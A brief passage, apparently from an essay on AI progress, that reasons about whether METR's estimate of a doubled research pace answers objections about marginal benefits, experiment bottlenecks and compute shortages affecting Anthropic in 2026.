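We can use METR's estimate to answer the point about marginal benefits, because a doubled pace is more than a marginal gain, but not the point about experiments. A doubling is below both limits, and Anthropic's supply of processors has grown, so we would expect much the same thing in 2026 whether or not a shortage of computing eventually stops the acceleration.
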